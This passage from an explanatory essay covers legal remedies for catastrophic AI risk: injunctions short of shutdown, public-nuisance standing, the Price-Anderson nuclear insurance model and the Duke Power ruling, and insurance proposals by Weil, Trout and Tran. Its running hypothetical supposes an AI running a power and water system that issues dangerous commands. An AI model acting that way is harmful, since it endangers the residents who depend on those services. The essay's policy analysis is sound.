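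A judge can also order a measure short of a shutdown. In *Bad River Band v. Enbridge Energy Company, Inc.* (2022), a tribe in Wisconsin feared that a river would erode its bank and expose an oil pipeline, which might then rupture. The federal judge took the danger seriously but told the two sides to work out an emergency plan instead of ordering an immediate shutdown. For the power and water system, a similar plan might require the developer to disconnect the AI if it issued a certain number of dangerous commands in a month.

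### What an AI plaintiff would have to show

A plaintiff seeking an injunction normally has to show that damages would be inadequate. That is easy when the threatened harm is death. For property or business losses, the plaintiff might argue that the developer would be unable to pay damages after a disaster. Section 49 of the American Law Institute's new remedies volume deals with defendants who may be unable to pay. A right to $1 million is a poor substitute for prevention if the developer could pay only $100,000.

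That argument is stronger for an order against the dangerous activity than for one preserving the developer's money. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges generally cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets just because a plaintiff suing for a debt fears the money will be gone by judgment. So the residents could not use a damages claim to make a federal judge freeze the developer's $100 billion.

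But a developer's inability to pay does not prove that a disaster is likely. Under the Wilsonville majority's test, the residents' 0.1% would be too low even if the developer had no money. The residents would need a judge who accepted something like Ryan's scale, and they would have to explain specifically how this system could fail. Tests in a simulated control room could help, much as the soil tests helped Wilsonville. A general forecast that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe would not show what this developer should stop doing.

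Who sues also matters, because a private person can usually sue over a public nuisance only after showing an injury different in kind from everyone else's. In 1939 the Oregon Supreme Court let commercial fishermen sue over polluted rivers because their livelihoods depended on the fish. The million residents would all lose the same power and water, so a developer could argue that none of them had a special injury. Public officials do not have to show one. California's attorney general is already using public nuisance law against OpenAI, although that case follows an actual break-in.

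Another problem is that litigation is slow. Wilsonville waited sixteen months for a judgment and four years for the final ruling, and a developer might replace its model several times in that period. The residents would therefore want a preliminary injunction, which applies until trial. In federal court, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) requires a plaintiff seeking one to show that irreparable injury is likely, not just possible.

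If the residents failed to get an order, they could not ask for money instead, because courts do not award damages for a nuisance that has not yet happened.

### Insurance for nuclear accidents

Congress faced a similar problem when it wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors. A 1957 federal study estimated that a severe accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. The experts it consulted put the yearly chance of such an accident at each large reactor between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Private insurers would cover only $60 million.

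The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, added $500 million in government protection and capped total liability at $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with money from the industry. The present arrangement has two layers. In 2024 Congress renewed it through 2065.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, in return for premiums from the operator | $500 million for each site |
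| Shared fund | All operators of large reactors, after an accident | Up to about $158 million for each reactor, or $15 billion for 95 reactors |
| Losses above the cap | Nobody, unless Congress acts | No guaranteed amount |

A surcharge of up to 5% on the second layer, mainly for legal costs, brings the total to about $16.3 billion. The shared fund consists of operators' promises to contribute if an accident uses up the first layer. Each operator need pay no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year. With 95 reactors, that would produce about $2.3 billion a year, so victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for the full amount.

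Operators have never had to contribute. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which the first layer easily covered.

If an accident is serious enough, the Act makes operators give up the defense that they were careful. Victims then need to prove only that the accident caused their injuries and how much they lost, though causation can be as hard to prove for radiation as it was for Roger Mauro's cancer risk.

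People who live near a working reactor receive nothing for the risk. The operator pays a premium for that risk to insurers, who pay the neighbors only if an accident happens. As a partial exception, the coverage has since 1988 included liability for a precautionary evacuation, when officials move people away from an imminent radiation danger even if no accident follows, and the reasonable extra costs to state and local governments. A comparable rule for AI could help the families downwind of the chemical plant if officials evacuated them after a near miss, but it would not pay them for continuing to live with the danger afterward.

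### The challenge to the cap

In the 1970s, people living near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the $560 million cap. They argued that it would leave victims of a major accident without full compensation, and a federal trial judge ruled the cap unconstitutional.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). Chief Justice Burger reasoned that Congress could limit liability to encourage a private nuclear industry. He accepted that any cap would be somewhat arbitrary because nobody could estimate the losses precisely, but he thought an accident that exceeded it was very unlikely. Congress had also promised to take whatever action was necessary after such an accident. In return for the cap, victims got an assured fund and did not have to prove carelessness. Burger considered this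 a fair substitute for an ordinary lawsuit, which might have ended with a bankrupt operator.

*Judges as Statesmen* (1978), an article in the environmental law journal ELR, described the court as jumping over the standing hurdles to reach that result. The neighbors' real complaint was about a disaster that would probably never happen, but to show a present injury they relied on the plants' everyday effects, such as warmer water in nearby lakes and small releases of radiation. The court accepted this because the companies would probably not have built the plants without the cap. Three justices thought the court should have dismissed the case without deciding whether the cap was constitutional.

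The decision would help Congress defend a similar cap for AI, but a cap set too low would leave the residents worse off than if they could sue. With a $16.3 billion fund, each of the million residents would receive at most $16,300 toward a $1 million loss, compared with as much as $100,000 from suing the developer, which has $100 billion. The fund would be better for them if the developer had only $5 billion, since it could then pay them only $5,000 each.

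### Insurance proposals for AI

Weil favors compulsory insurance that would require developers to carry more coverage if their models have more dangerous capabilities. A company selling a simple scheduling program might need little coverage, while one whose model could attack power systems would need a great deal. If no insurer would sell the second company a policy it could afford, the company could not deploy the model. This would have much the same effect as an injunction, but the residents would not have to prove anything in court.

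This would not pay them for the risk either. A premium equal to the full expected cost of the power failure, $1 billion, would give the developer a reason to install the controls. But with a policy limit of $10 billion, the insurer's expected payment would be only 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million. A premium based on that payment would be too low to make the developer install the controls, so the law would have to require much more coverage or the insurer would have to insist on the controls.

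Cristian Trout, who warned that Weil's punitive damages might be unconstitutional, proposed a way around that limit in his 2024 paper *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. The government would act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee based on the risk. To estimate the risk, it would survey experts, including the developers' own staff, and reward answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. This scoring method is meant to encourage honesty when nobody can check the answers. The fees would help pay for safety research.

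Of these schemes, Trout's comes closest to making a developer pay in full for a tail risk. The fee on a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss could be $1 billion, even if no insurer could cover the loss. But honest experts, like the underwriters in Carpenter's method, could all be wrong in the same direction. If they underestimated the chance by a factor of 100, the fee would be $10 million and the developer would again skip the controls. The government would also owe up to $1 trillion if the system failed.

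*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) develops a private version. Lawmakers would require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, with rules that encouraged them to use one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. The law would exclude routine risks because customers and competitors already give companies some reason to avoid ordinary product failures. The law would also forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, since the developer would still bear the risk.

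Trout expects an insurer like this to inspect developers and demand safeguards. A mutual's members would have a further reason to watch each other, because a disaster at one company could damage the reputation of the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did. Nuclear operators responded to that accident by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, but reports that it did not fund the research.)

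### Could anyone insure the risk?

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes failed to counteract this. Some have charged too little to win customers, and others have relied on superficial checks or helped clients hide information. He argues that a single specialized insurer would do better, partly because it would not have to cut prices to compete. Without competition, it could also overcharge, although a mutual insurer would have less reason to overcharge its members.

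Pricing is a more basic difficulty. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) points out that insurers need to classify risks, pool them and estimate their probability. Insurers are already testing policies for losses from chatbot errors, where they can identify the victims and measure the harm. For a catastrophe, they may know neither the odds nor the cost. Congress set up the nuclear insurance system when experts disagreed about the odds of an accident by a factor of 10,000, which suggests that such uncertainty need not prevent insurance altogether. But that system had a low cap and $500 million of public protection.

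Pooling liability would also be harder among AI developers. If five of them promised to create a $15 billion shared fund, each would have to contribute $3 billion, about 19 times what an operator owes for one reactor. To cover a $1 trillion disaster, each would need $200 billion. If all five had used similar training methods, the same flaw might also cause several of their systems to fail at once, so that developers facing their own losses would have to help pay for the others'. Reactors can share design faults too, but a software update can spread a flaw to every copy of an AI system overnight.

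Tran accepts that the state often has to back insurance for nuclear-scale losses, but questions whether the public should do this for private AI companies. Taxpayers may be more willing to support vaccines or renewable energy, whose public benefits are clearer. A developer's national fund might also be closed to victims in other countries, and governments competing over AI might not agree to create an international one.

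No legislature appears to have adopted any of these proposals by December 2026. The European Union has revised its product liability rules to help people harmed by software prove their claims, but it never adopted the separate AI liability directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022. Even that directive would only have required the Commission to consider, some years later, whether developers should have to buy insurance.
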